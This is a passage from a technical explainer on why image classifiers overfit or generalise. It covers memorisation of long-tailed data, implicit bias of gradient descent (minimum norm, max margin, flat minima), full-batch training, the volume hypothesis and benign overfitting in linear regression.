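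This comparison holds $\alpha$ fixed, so a network twice as wide also trains on twice as many examples. Wen and colleagues instead widened their networks on the same CIFAR-10 images. The delay also depends on small initial weights. If the $a_i$ start at order $\sqrt{m}$, the network can soon begin fitting noise, and it skips some or all of the feature learning. With large enough initial weights, the network reaches a perfect fit in a time of order 1, but its test error is worse.

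The delay explains why an image classifier's test accuracy can stay level for a long time before it falls. It doesn't explain why many classifiers fit their training set perfectly and continue training without losing test accuracy, because in the model a network that has fitted the noise has also overfitted. Clean labels could explain the difference. In the well-matched case with $\tau = 0$, training error is already close to zero at the end of the first regime, and there is no noise to memorise.

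The calculation is also partly approximate. It uses *dynamical mean-field theory*, a method from the physics of disordered materials. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the method replaces the interactions among neurons with an effective random influence and a memory of past states, so that a few functions of time describe the whole network. Montanari and Urbani also replace each example's error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Their predictions nonetheless match simulations of real two-layer networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. They expect overfitting to start at a time proportional to $m$, but they could not determine the exact scaling from their numerical solutions.

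They proved two results without the Gaussian approximation. One shows that the actual weights closely follow the equations of the first regime up to a time that grows like $(\log m)^{1/3}$. The other bounds the generalisation gap by

$$\frac{C'(a_0 + a_1 t)^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $a_0$ limits the initial second-layer weights, and $a_1$ and $C'$ don't depend on $m$. The gap is therefore negligible as long as $t$ is much smaller than $m^{1/4}$. This confirms that overfitting starts later as $m$ grows, but falls far short of the predicted scale. For $m = 10{,}000$, $m^{1/4}$ is only 10.

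A network can unlearn features without memorising noise. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) analysed a similar network trained on fresh data at every step, so it had no fixed training set to overfit. For some combinations of target, nonlinearity and initial second-layer weights, the network still learned the feature and then lost it as its second-layer weights grew. Its test loss kept falling, but only to the level of a network that never learns features. The loss of features and the rise in test error, which occur together in Montanari and Urbani's model, are therefore separate effects.

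Both models are very different from an image classifier, which has many layers, usually trains on cross-entropy loss and takes highly structured inputs. The models show that learning and overfitting can happen on very different time scales, but they can't predict the epoch at which a ResNet will begin to overfit.

### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman argues that memorisation can also help, because on realistic data a network needs to memorise some examples to get close to the lowest possible test error. The argument starts from the fact that a class contains many subtypes. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subtypes are common and a great many are rare, which gives the data a *long tail*.

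Suppose that white frogs make up one in 50,000 pictures and that a training set of 50,000 images contains exactly one. Trained without that image, the network always classifies white frogs as birds. If it memorises the image as "frog", it also classifies 80% of other white frogs correctly. This one subtype adds 0.0016 percentage points to test accuracy, but 1,000 subtypes like it would add 1.6 points.

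The training set might also contain 1,000 freak images, such as a frog hidden behind a glare of light, that resemble nothing in the test set. Memorising them gains nothing, but the network can't distinguish a rare subtype from a freak using a single example. Fitting all 2,000 images gains it the full 1.6 points, which it would miss by ignoring them all.

Feldman turned this into a theorem. In the simplest version, each subtype has a frequency $q$ drawn from a known spread of frequencies, and the expected test error of any learning method satisfies

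$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + c_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[k], \qquad c_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2(1-q)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)^{n-1}]}$$

where $k$ is the number of subtypes that appear once in the training set and that the method gets wrong there. The factor $c_1$ is the expected frequency of a subtype, given that it appeared exactly once among $n$ examples. It is large enough to matter if many subtypes have frequencies near $1/n$, and negligible if none do.

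In one standard long-tailed distribution, the frequency of the $i$-th most common subtype is proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, $c_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype. With ten classes, a method that fails to fit these examples has a test error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible method, whose error is about 15%. For real images, the argument also requires that fitting one member of a subtype helps with others, as in the frog example. Feldman considers this likely for neural networks but proves it only for simpler classifiers.

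Memorising unusual examples can still be worthwhile when some labels are wrong. If the label of the lone white frog is probably correct, fitting it is the best choice. But if an ordinary green frog is labelled "truck", thousands of other frogs already show the right answer, and memorising the error can only hurt. Feldman notes that in most benchmark datasets, the wrong labels are few and mainly on unusual images. Random label flips mostly affect ordinary images, which may partly explain why they do so much more damage than the errors already in the data.

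Feldman's claim is stronger than saying that memorisation is harmless. Theories of harmless interpolation show that a method can fit noisy data perfectly and still get close to the lowest possible error. But for the problems they cover, some method that doesn't fit the noise does at least as well, so they give no reason to prefer a perfect fit. If Feldman is right, preventing memorisation should lower test accuracy. He cites training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. In one study, these methods reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. They also add random noise during training, so the lower accuracy may not come entirely from reduced memorisation.

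### Measuring which examples help

Feldman defines how strongly a training procedure memorises image $i$ of its training set as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i)$$

Here $P_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the chance that a network trained on the whole set gives the image its training label, and $P_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same chance for a network trained on all the other images. For the white frog, the score is 1. The score's average over examples and training sets equals the expected generalisation gap. A wide gap therefore indicates much memorisation, though some of it may be useful.

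Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much memorised images help in practice. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, giving each network a random 70% of the training images, because retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs. For every training image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They measured the image's *influence* on a test image in the same way, as the change in the chance of classifying the test image correctly.

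They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

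Removing the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100 lowered a ResNet50's test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. So these memorised images helped almost only with a few test images that resembled them, as the white frog does.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so some of them are useless. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, also stresses that not every memorised rare example significantly affects a test example.

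Part of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Nearly all pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. But over 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar images from different sources. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang's measurements are good evidence that it applies to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though the effect is only a few percentage points.

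These findings also suggest why test accuracy can keep rising after a network has fitted most of the training set. If networks learn exceptions late, late training fits both rare, correctly labelled images, which help with similar test images, and wrong labels, which do harm. Test accuracy would rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. This remains an inference, because Feldman and Zhang measured finished networks, not the order in which the networks memorised images.

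### Predicting random labels from a trained network

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) tracks memorisation during ordinary training. The method gives each training image a fixed random label in addition to its true one. An extra output layer, the *random label prediction head*, learns to predict the random label from the network's last hidden layer, while the rest of the network learns only from the true labels. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the head can succeed only if the hidden layer carries information that identifies individual images.

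When a vision transformer was trained on ImageNet with 100,000 possible random labels, the head eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Its accuracy began to rise slightly before training and test accuracy diverged, around epoch 20. Becker and colleagues call this divergence the start of overfitting, in the sense of a widening generalisation gap. To check whether the head had just needed time to learn, they also trained new heads on saved versions of the network. The new heads also did poorly on the early versions, which supports the view that memorisation builds up over training.

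They then added a penalty that trains the network to make the random labels unpredictable. At a well-chosen strength, the penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it left a Wide ResNet's training accuracy unchanged but lowered its test accuracy. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also did worse with the penalty, so the difference seems to come from the data and not the architecture.

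Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind of image. In line with this, the penalty improved ImageNet accuracy only when they trained on a large part of the dataset. On a version of ImageNet with artificially rare classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. The penalty helped substantially when they added wrong labels to ImageNet. Near-duplicate images explain part of the CIFAR-100 result, because the penalty did less damage on a version of the dataset without them.

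The head and Feldman's score measure different things, and the correlation between them across CIFAR-100 images was only 0.08. An ordinary picture of a bee can have a low Feldman score, because a network trained on other bee pictures can still label it correctly, while the hidden layer contains details that identify that picture. The head also can't show whether the classifier uses those details. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer of the ImageNet transformer, random labels became easier to predict from some earlier layers, so the network had partly moved the memorised information instead of discarding it.

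## Which perfect fit gradient descent selects

An overparameterised network can fit its training images perfectly in many ways, and some of these fits are useless on new images. To produce one, we could add the CIFAR-10 test images to the training set with random labels and train until the network fits all the labels. It would classify all 50,000 original training images correctly but do no better than chance on the test set. Ordinary training doesn't end at fits like this, although they also have zero error on the original training set. One proposed reason is *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some perfect fits and not others, even without an explicit penalty.

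### The shortest solution of a linear problem

The simplest example has two weights and one training example. The input is $x = (1, 2)$, the correct output is 5, and the model predicts $w \cdot x$, so a perfect fit requires

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights $w$ perfectly fit the single example $x = (1, 2)$ with target 5, including $(1, 2)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 0)$. With the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - 5)^2$, the gradient is $(w \cdot x - 5)\,x$, so every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of $(1, 2)$ to the weights. If the weights start at $(0, 0)$, they keep the form $\alpha(1, 2)$. A perfect fit then requires $5\alpha = 5$, so training ends at $(1, 2)$. This is the solution with the smallest norm, about 2.24, compared with 5 for $(5, 0)$.

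The same reasoning works with $n$ examples and more weights than examples, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and $y$ the list of correct outputs. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds a multiple of some training input, so from zero the weights always have the form $w = X^\top\alpha$. A perfect fit then requires

$$XX^\top\alpha = y$$

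which has exactly one solution if no training input is a combination of the others. Any other perfect fit is $w + v$ with $Xv = 0$. Since $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, it is also perpendicular to $w$, and

$$\|w + v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

So every other perfect fit is longer.

Starting from a different point, $(3, -4)$, the weights again move along the direction $(1, 2)$, but they reach a perfect fit at $(5, 0)$. In general, gradient descent on this loss finds the perfect fit closest to where it started. The fits $(1, 2)$ and $(5, 0)$ agree on the training example, but on the new input $(1, 0)$ they predict 1 and 5. We can't determine which is right from the training example, so a preference for short solutions helps only if short solutions tend to be closer to the truth.

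Minimum-norm fits often classify new images well. Zhang and colleagues computed them directly with kernel methods, which replace each dot product in $XX^\top$ with another measure of similarity between two images. On MNIST, a perfect fit to the raw pixels with no regularisation had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with Gabor wavelets, which respond to edges of different sizes and orientations, halved the error to 0.6%. Adding a weight penalty improved neither result. On CIFAR-10, test error was 46% with raw pixels and 17% with features from a convolutional network whose 32,000 filters were random. A penalty lowered the latter error to 15%. Deep networks are therefore not the only models that can fit their training data perfectly and still have low test error.

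The norm of a solution is a poor guide to its test error. Wavelet preprocessing raised the norm of the MNIST solution from about 220 to 390 while halving the error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that minimum norm is only a small piece of the explanation. Their counterexample shows that the choice of features can matter more than the norm, and a deep network learns its own features. Because it compares solutions for two different sets of features, it doesn't show that a solution with a larger norm would have done better for either set.

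### The largest margin

Most image classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which has no minimum-norm perfect fit to reach. Take a linear classifier with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The two-class form of cross-entropy is the *logistic loss* $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$ is the example's *margin*, which is positive if the classifier is right. If $w$ classifies every training example correctly, $2w$ does too, with a lower loss. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making the weights larger, but the predicted class depends only on the direction of $w$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in the norm of $w$ while its direction slowly rotates.

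Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the direction goes. If some linear classifier fits all the training labels, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution that appeared in Wen and colleagues' theorem, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of $w(t)$ therefore approaches that of $\hat{w}$, the classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

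When an example's margin $m$ is large, its logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and its contribution to the gradient shrinks at the same rate. An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the gradient, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

Unlike the result for squared loss, this one holds for any starting point and any small enough learning rate, but it depends on the loss and the optimiser. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the direction need not approach the max-margin solution if the loss falls off too slowly at large margins. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, ended at a different perfect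 fit.

The rotation is extremely slow. The distance to the max-margin direction shrinks as $1/\log t$, while the training loss shrinks as $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves the distance but reduces the loss a thousandfold. This may explain why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero, as it did in most of Papyan and colleagues' runs.

A large margin is useful because a new example that differs slightly from a training example is less likely to fall on the other side of the boundary. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) links margin to generalization through bounds on test error that improve as the margin grows. But the max-margin solution maximizes the margin for whatever labels the training set contains, including the flipped ones in Wen and colleagues' linear model. Whether a perfect fit can still predict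 well despite wrong labels depends on further conditions, such as the number of directions it can use to fit them.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many deep networks. A network is *homogeneous* of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional networks have this property if they use the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and have no bias terms (constants added in each layer). The order $L$ is then the number of layers. For two classes and a single output $f_\theta(x)$, Lyu and Li define the *normalised margin* as

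$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i \, y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

Dividing by $\|\theta\|^L$ cancels the effect of scaling up the weights. They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a slightly smoothed version of this margin never decreases. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps.

The direction of the weights then approaches a *KKT point* of the margin problem, which satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum but may not have the largest possible margin. This guarantee is weaker than the linear result. Soudry and colleagues also note that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent max-margin solutions, so something besides the margin must determine which one gradient descent reaches.

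In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Raising the rate as the loss fell increased the margin to about 0.0012. At ordinary learning rates, training probably stops far from the limit that the theory describes.

### Why test loss can rise while error stays still

Growing weights also explain why test loss can rise late in training even if the classifier isn't getting worse. Suppose that 5% of test examples have a margin of $-1$ and the rest have a margin of $+1$. The mean logistic loss is

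$$0.95 \log(1 + e^{-1}) + 0.05 \log(1 + e^{1}) \approx 0.36$$

Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 10 changes the margins from $-1$ and $+1$ to $-10$ and $+10$. The error stays at 5%, but the mean loss rises to 0.50 because each mistake now has a loss of about 10, while the correctly classified examples contribute almost nothing.

In between, the loss falls and then rises. It is lowest, at about 0.20, when the weights are about 2.9 times their original size. There, the classifier gives its answers a probability of 95%, which matches its accuracy. At larger weights, the classifier is overconfident, and the loss from its mistakes grows faster than the loss from its correct answers shrinks. A plot of loss against training time would look like textbook overfitting, even though every prediction stayed the same.

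Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss on a validation set eventually grows at least as fast as $\log t$ if the max-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and found the same pattern:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
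| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. If nearly all the loss at epoch 4,000 comes from the 8.9% of images that the network misclassifies, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

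Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training. Growing weights may also explain the rising validation loss in Wen and colleagues' long ImageNet run, but they can't explain a fall in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 run is only modest evidence for a growing margin, because most of the fall in validation error came before the training error reached zero, and the last 2,000 epochs lowered validation error by only 0.02 percentage points.

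### Flat minima

Another account of implicit bias concerns the shape of the training loss around the final weights. At a *flat minimum*, the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, while at a sharp one it rises steeply. Intuitively, the loss on new images has roughly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted, and this shift raises the loss at the final weights less when the minimum is flat. The usual measure of *sharpness* is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives.

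The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum in one dimension, the loss is about $\frac{1}{2}s\theta^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness and $\theta$ the distance from the minimum. A step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta s)\,\theta$$

The distance shrinks only if $1 - \eta s$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $s < 2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a minimum with sharpness 25 multiplies the distance by $-1.5$ at each step, so the weights overshoot it by more each time and move away. They can settle only where the sharpness is below 20.

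In practice, networks train close to this limit. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which sharpness rose during training to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling on average. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*.

It is less clear whether flatness causes good test performance. Matveev and colleagues cite studies that found little correlation between the two, and several cases in which sharper minima did better. One difficulty is that the same classifier can have very different sharpness depending on the relative sizes of the weights in its layers. For a two-layer model $f(x) = abx$ that has to output 1 for the input 1, the sharpness at a perfect fit with squared loss is $a^2 + b^2$. That is 2 for $a = b = 1$ and about 100 for $a = 10$, $b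 = 0.1$, though both compute the same function.

Flatness also can't explain everything that minimum norm explains. Zhang and colleagues point out that all perfect fits of a linear model have the same curvature. In the two-weight example, $(1, 2)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have a sharpness of 5, so flatness gives no reason to prefer either.

### When low norm and low sharpness conflict

In the model $f(x) = abx$, the flattest perfect fit also has the smallest norm, because a perfect fit's sharpness equals its squared norm. Matveev and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for real networks, so the two accounts need to be separated. They trained small fully connected networks on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step. The runs started from the same small weights, ended at the same training loss, and differed only in learning rate.

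Below a critical learning rate, the final norm and sharpness hardly changed as the learning rate $\eta$ varied. Above it, sharpness fell roughly as $2/\eta$ while the norm generally rose. The critical rate is about $2/s$, where $s$ is the greatest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach before getting to the same loss. The same trade-off appeared with the full datasets, with convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with measures of sharpness that don't change when the layers are rescaled.

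The lowest norm never gave the best test performance. On MNIST with squared loss, test loss was lowest at an intermediate learning rate, where neither norm nor sharpness was at its minimum. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was weaker with cross-entropy and absent with squared loss.

To understand the conflict, Matveev and colleagues analysed a model that multiplies each input by the square of a weight, trained on a single example. For the example above, a perfect fit requires $w_1^2 + 2w_2^2 = 5$, and the sharpness at a perfect fit is $4(w_1^2 + 4w_2^2)$. The shortest solution uses only the larger input, because a smaller weight is enough to fit the example. The flattest solution uses only the smaller input, because changes to that input's weight affect the output less.

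Suppose the true rule is to add the two inputs, and noise made the output 5 instead of 3. The last column below gives the expected squared error, excluding noise, on new inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution.

| Perfect fit | $w_1^2$ | $w_2^2$ | Squared norm | Sharpness | Learning rate must be below | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
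| Best on new inputs | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 34.4 | 0.058 | 0.8 |
| Flattest | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 17 |

A learning rate slightly above 0.05 rules out the shortest solution but not the best one. In Matveev and colleagues' simulations of this kind of model, a carefully chosen learning rate brought gradient descent close to the best solution. Implicit bias therefore varies with the learning rate, and researchers tune it, often without knowing it, when they pick the learning rate with the best validation score. The theory covers only very simple models, and the experiments leave out the randomness of small batches.

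### Training without random batches

Many researchers have credited that randomness for SGD's good performance, since noisy steps might move the weights out of sharp minima. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. The network still trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. From the third row on, each row below keeps the changes from the row above.

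| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty over smaller groups of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

*Gradient clipping* shortens any step whose gradient is too long, which keeps training stable. The penalty comes from earlier mathematical work on SGD. To a good approximation, SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and $k$ batches per epoch behaves as if it were minimising

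$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|\nabla L_j(\theta)\|^2$$

where $L$ is the loss on the whole training set and $L_j$ the loss on batch $j$. The extra term favours weights at which every batch has a small gradient, and not just the average over batches. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly. When they also added it to ordinary SGD, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as we would expect if SGD already had the same preference.

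Most of the initial 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. With clipping, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, and the gap shrank to about two points, which the penalty closed.

Random augmentation was also unnecessary. Without augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17% accuracy, while SGD reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after Geiping and colleagues retuned it. With ten fixed augmented copies of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11% with no randomness during training.

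So the noise isn't essential, but the experiment isn't evidence against implicit bias in general. Full-batch training is still gradient descent, and the margin results apply most directly to it. The last two points of accuracy also came from explicitly adding one of SGD's implicit biases to the loss.

### Optimiser or architecture

A more radical test drops gradient descent altogether. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with a method they call *guess and check*, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. A random guess at $n$ two-class labels is right with a probability of about $1/2^n$, or one in four billion for 32 images, so the method works only for tiny training sets. They used 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights.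 The random fits did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD.

Chiang and colleagues propose the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training set, those that do well on new images take up far more space, so almost any search will find one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) relates volume to flatness, explaining that a minimum twice as flat along each of $N$ parameters occupies $2^N$ times the volume. On this view, performance on new images depends mainly on the architecture, and the optimiser is secondary. In support, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that a VGG network did far better than a linear model with each of 13 training methods, 11 of them gradient-based.

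The comparison with SGD has two weaknesses. In a talk on the paper, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights, and that SGD would otherwise "perform much much better". *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) points out the second weakness, which is that Chiang and colleagues started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. These weights are so large that the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly, so training practically stops while images are still close to the decision boundary.

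Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random fits. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the random fits didn't improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change their predictions. Widening the network improved accuracy for SGD but not for random fits, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding depth reduced accuracy about equally for both, which suggests that the architecture caused the drop.

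Theoretical results are also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of several matrices has to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements (*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, 2025). They proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data. They also proved that, in the purely linear case, it improves as more matrices are multiplied together, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well in all their experiments.

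The size of the training set may explain some of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared the two methods on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Guess and check would never finish at these sizes, so they used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$ and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their sampling method, borrowed from physics, flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches the rare ones. The advantage of gradient-based training over a random perfect fit generally shrank as the training set grew.

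Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, offer a reason why random fits can work. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the right answers, and we pick at random among all the perfect fits of a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$. The larger network can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways, and these take up most of the volume once there is enough data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at most about

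$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

for $n$ training examples. The cost of an oversized network thus grows with its width, not its squared width as a count of its parameters would suggest. The argument depends on a simple explanation of the data existing at all, which connects it to theories of simplicity.

Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound for large training sets is about $W\epsilon$. For a network of width $W = 100$, the bound reaches 1 when 1% of the labels are wrong, so it is uninformative at the noise levels at which researchers have seen image classifiers overfit.

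The evidence suggests that neither the optimiser nor the architecture fully explains the low overfitting. With 16 training images, properly initialised SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as random perfect fits. But Zhang and colleagues found a wide gap between their Inception network and their perceptrons, so architecture clearly matters at realistic sizes. No one has sampled random perfect fits for a network and training set that large.

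### The same optimiser in adversarial training

Robust overfitting occurs with the same optimiser as standard training, so it refutes the strong claim that gradient descent prevents late-stage overfitting whatever it is minimising. Growing weights can't explain it the way they explain rising validation loss, because Rice and colleagues measured error, not loss. Label noise refutes that claim more directly, because the optimiser and loss function both stay the same and only some of the labels change.

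Neither result shows that implicit bias is unimportant in standard training on clean labels. The max-margin theorems assume a fixed training set, but adversarial training changes the perturbations to the images as the weights change. The same implicit bias may lead to a good classifier for one training objective and a worse one for another.

However, the linear theory does not predict the difference between the two kinds of training. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$ moves each example straight towards the boundary, reducing its distance by exactly $\varepsilon$. The weight direction that keeps the nearest example farthest from the boundary is therefore the same with or without perturbations, as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that distance. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the best direction can change because the reduction depends on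 the direction of the weights. But Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting with both kinds of perturbation.

By contrast, Lyu and Li found that during long standard training, the $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to change the network's prediction grew noticeably on both training and test images. Papyan and colleagues found a similar result.

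## How memorised errors can spare average accuracy and harm robustness

A network can fit a wrong label exactly and still classify almost everything else correctly. If a training photograph of a frog is labelled "truck", the network learns to classify that photograph as a truck, but the error may extend only to a small region of nearly identical images. Test images hardly ever fall in that region, so test accuracy barely changes. But an adversary who can alter a test image slightly may be able to move it there. Benign overfitting therefore means that the damage from memorised errors falls on inputs that almost never occur by chance.

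### Hiding noise in many weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm perfect fit of a linear model, which is the fit that gradient descent reaches from zero weights. The outputs contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are their variances along perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. Let $S_k$ be the total variance of the directions that remain after the first $k$, and let $Q_k$ be the sum of the squares of their variances. Two *effective ranks* describe these remaining directions:

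$$r_k = \frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{S_k^2}{Q_k}$$

Both are ways of counting directions. If $p$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal $p$. If one direction dominates the rest, both are close to 1. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant. If $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error on new inputs of about

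$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign if both terms shrink to zero as $n$ grows, and if $r_0/n$ does too, which keeps the fit from distorting the true signal. So there must be few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and far more weak ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs have 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.001. The part of each input in the weak directions, $t_i$, has a squared length of about 100. To fit a noise value $\xi_i$, the solution adds roughly $\xi_i t_i/100$ to the weights, which changes the prediction for that training input by $\xi_i$. The prediction for a new input changes by only about 0.3% of $\xi_i$, because random vectors in 100,000 dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. The effects of all 1,000 examples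 partly cancel and add an error of about $0.01\sigma^2$, which is the term $n/R_{k^*}$. The ten strong directions add a similar amount.

The linear model of Wen and colleagues fails this test because its number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of examples. When there are infinitely many directions with fixed variances, overfitting is benign only if the variances fall at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting occurs much more easily in a finite-dimensional space whose dimension grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that when a perfect fit minimises some other norm, whether it is benign can also depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

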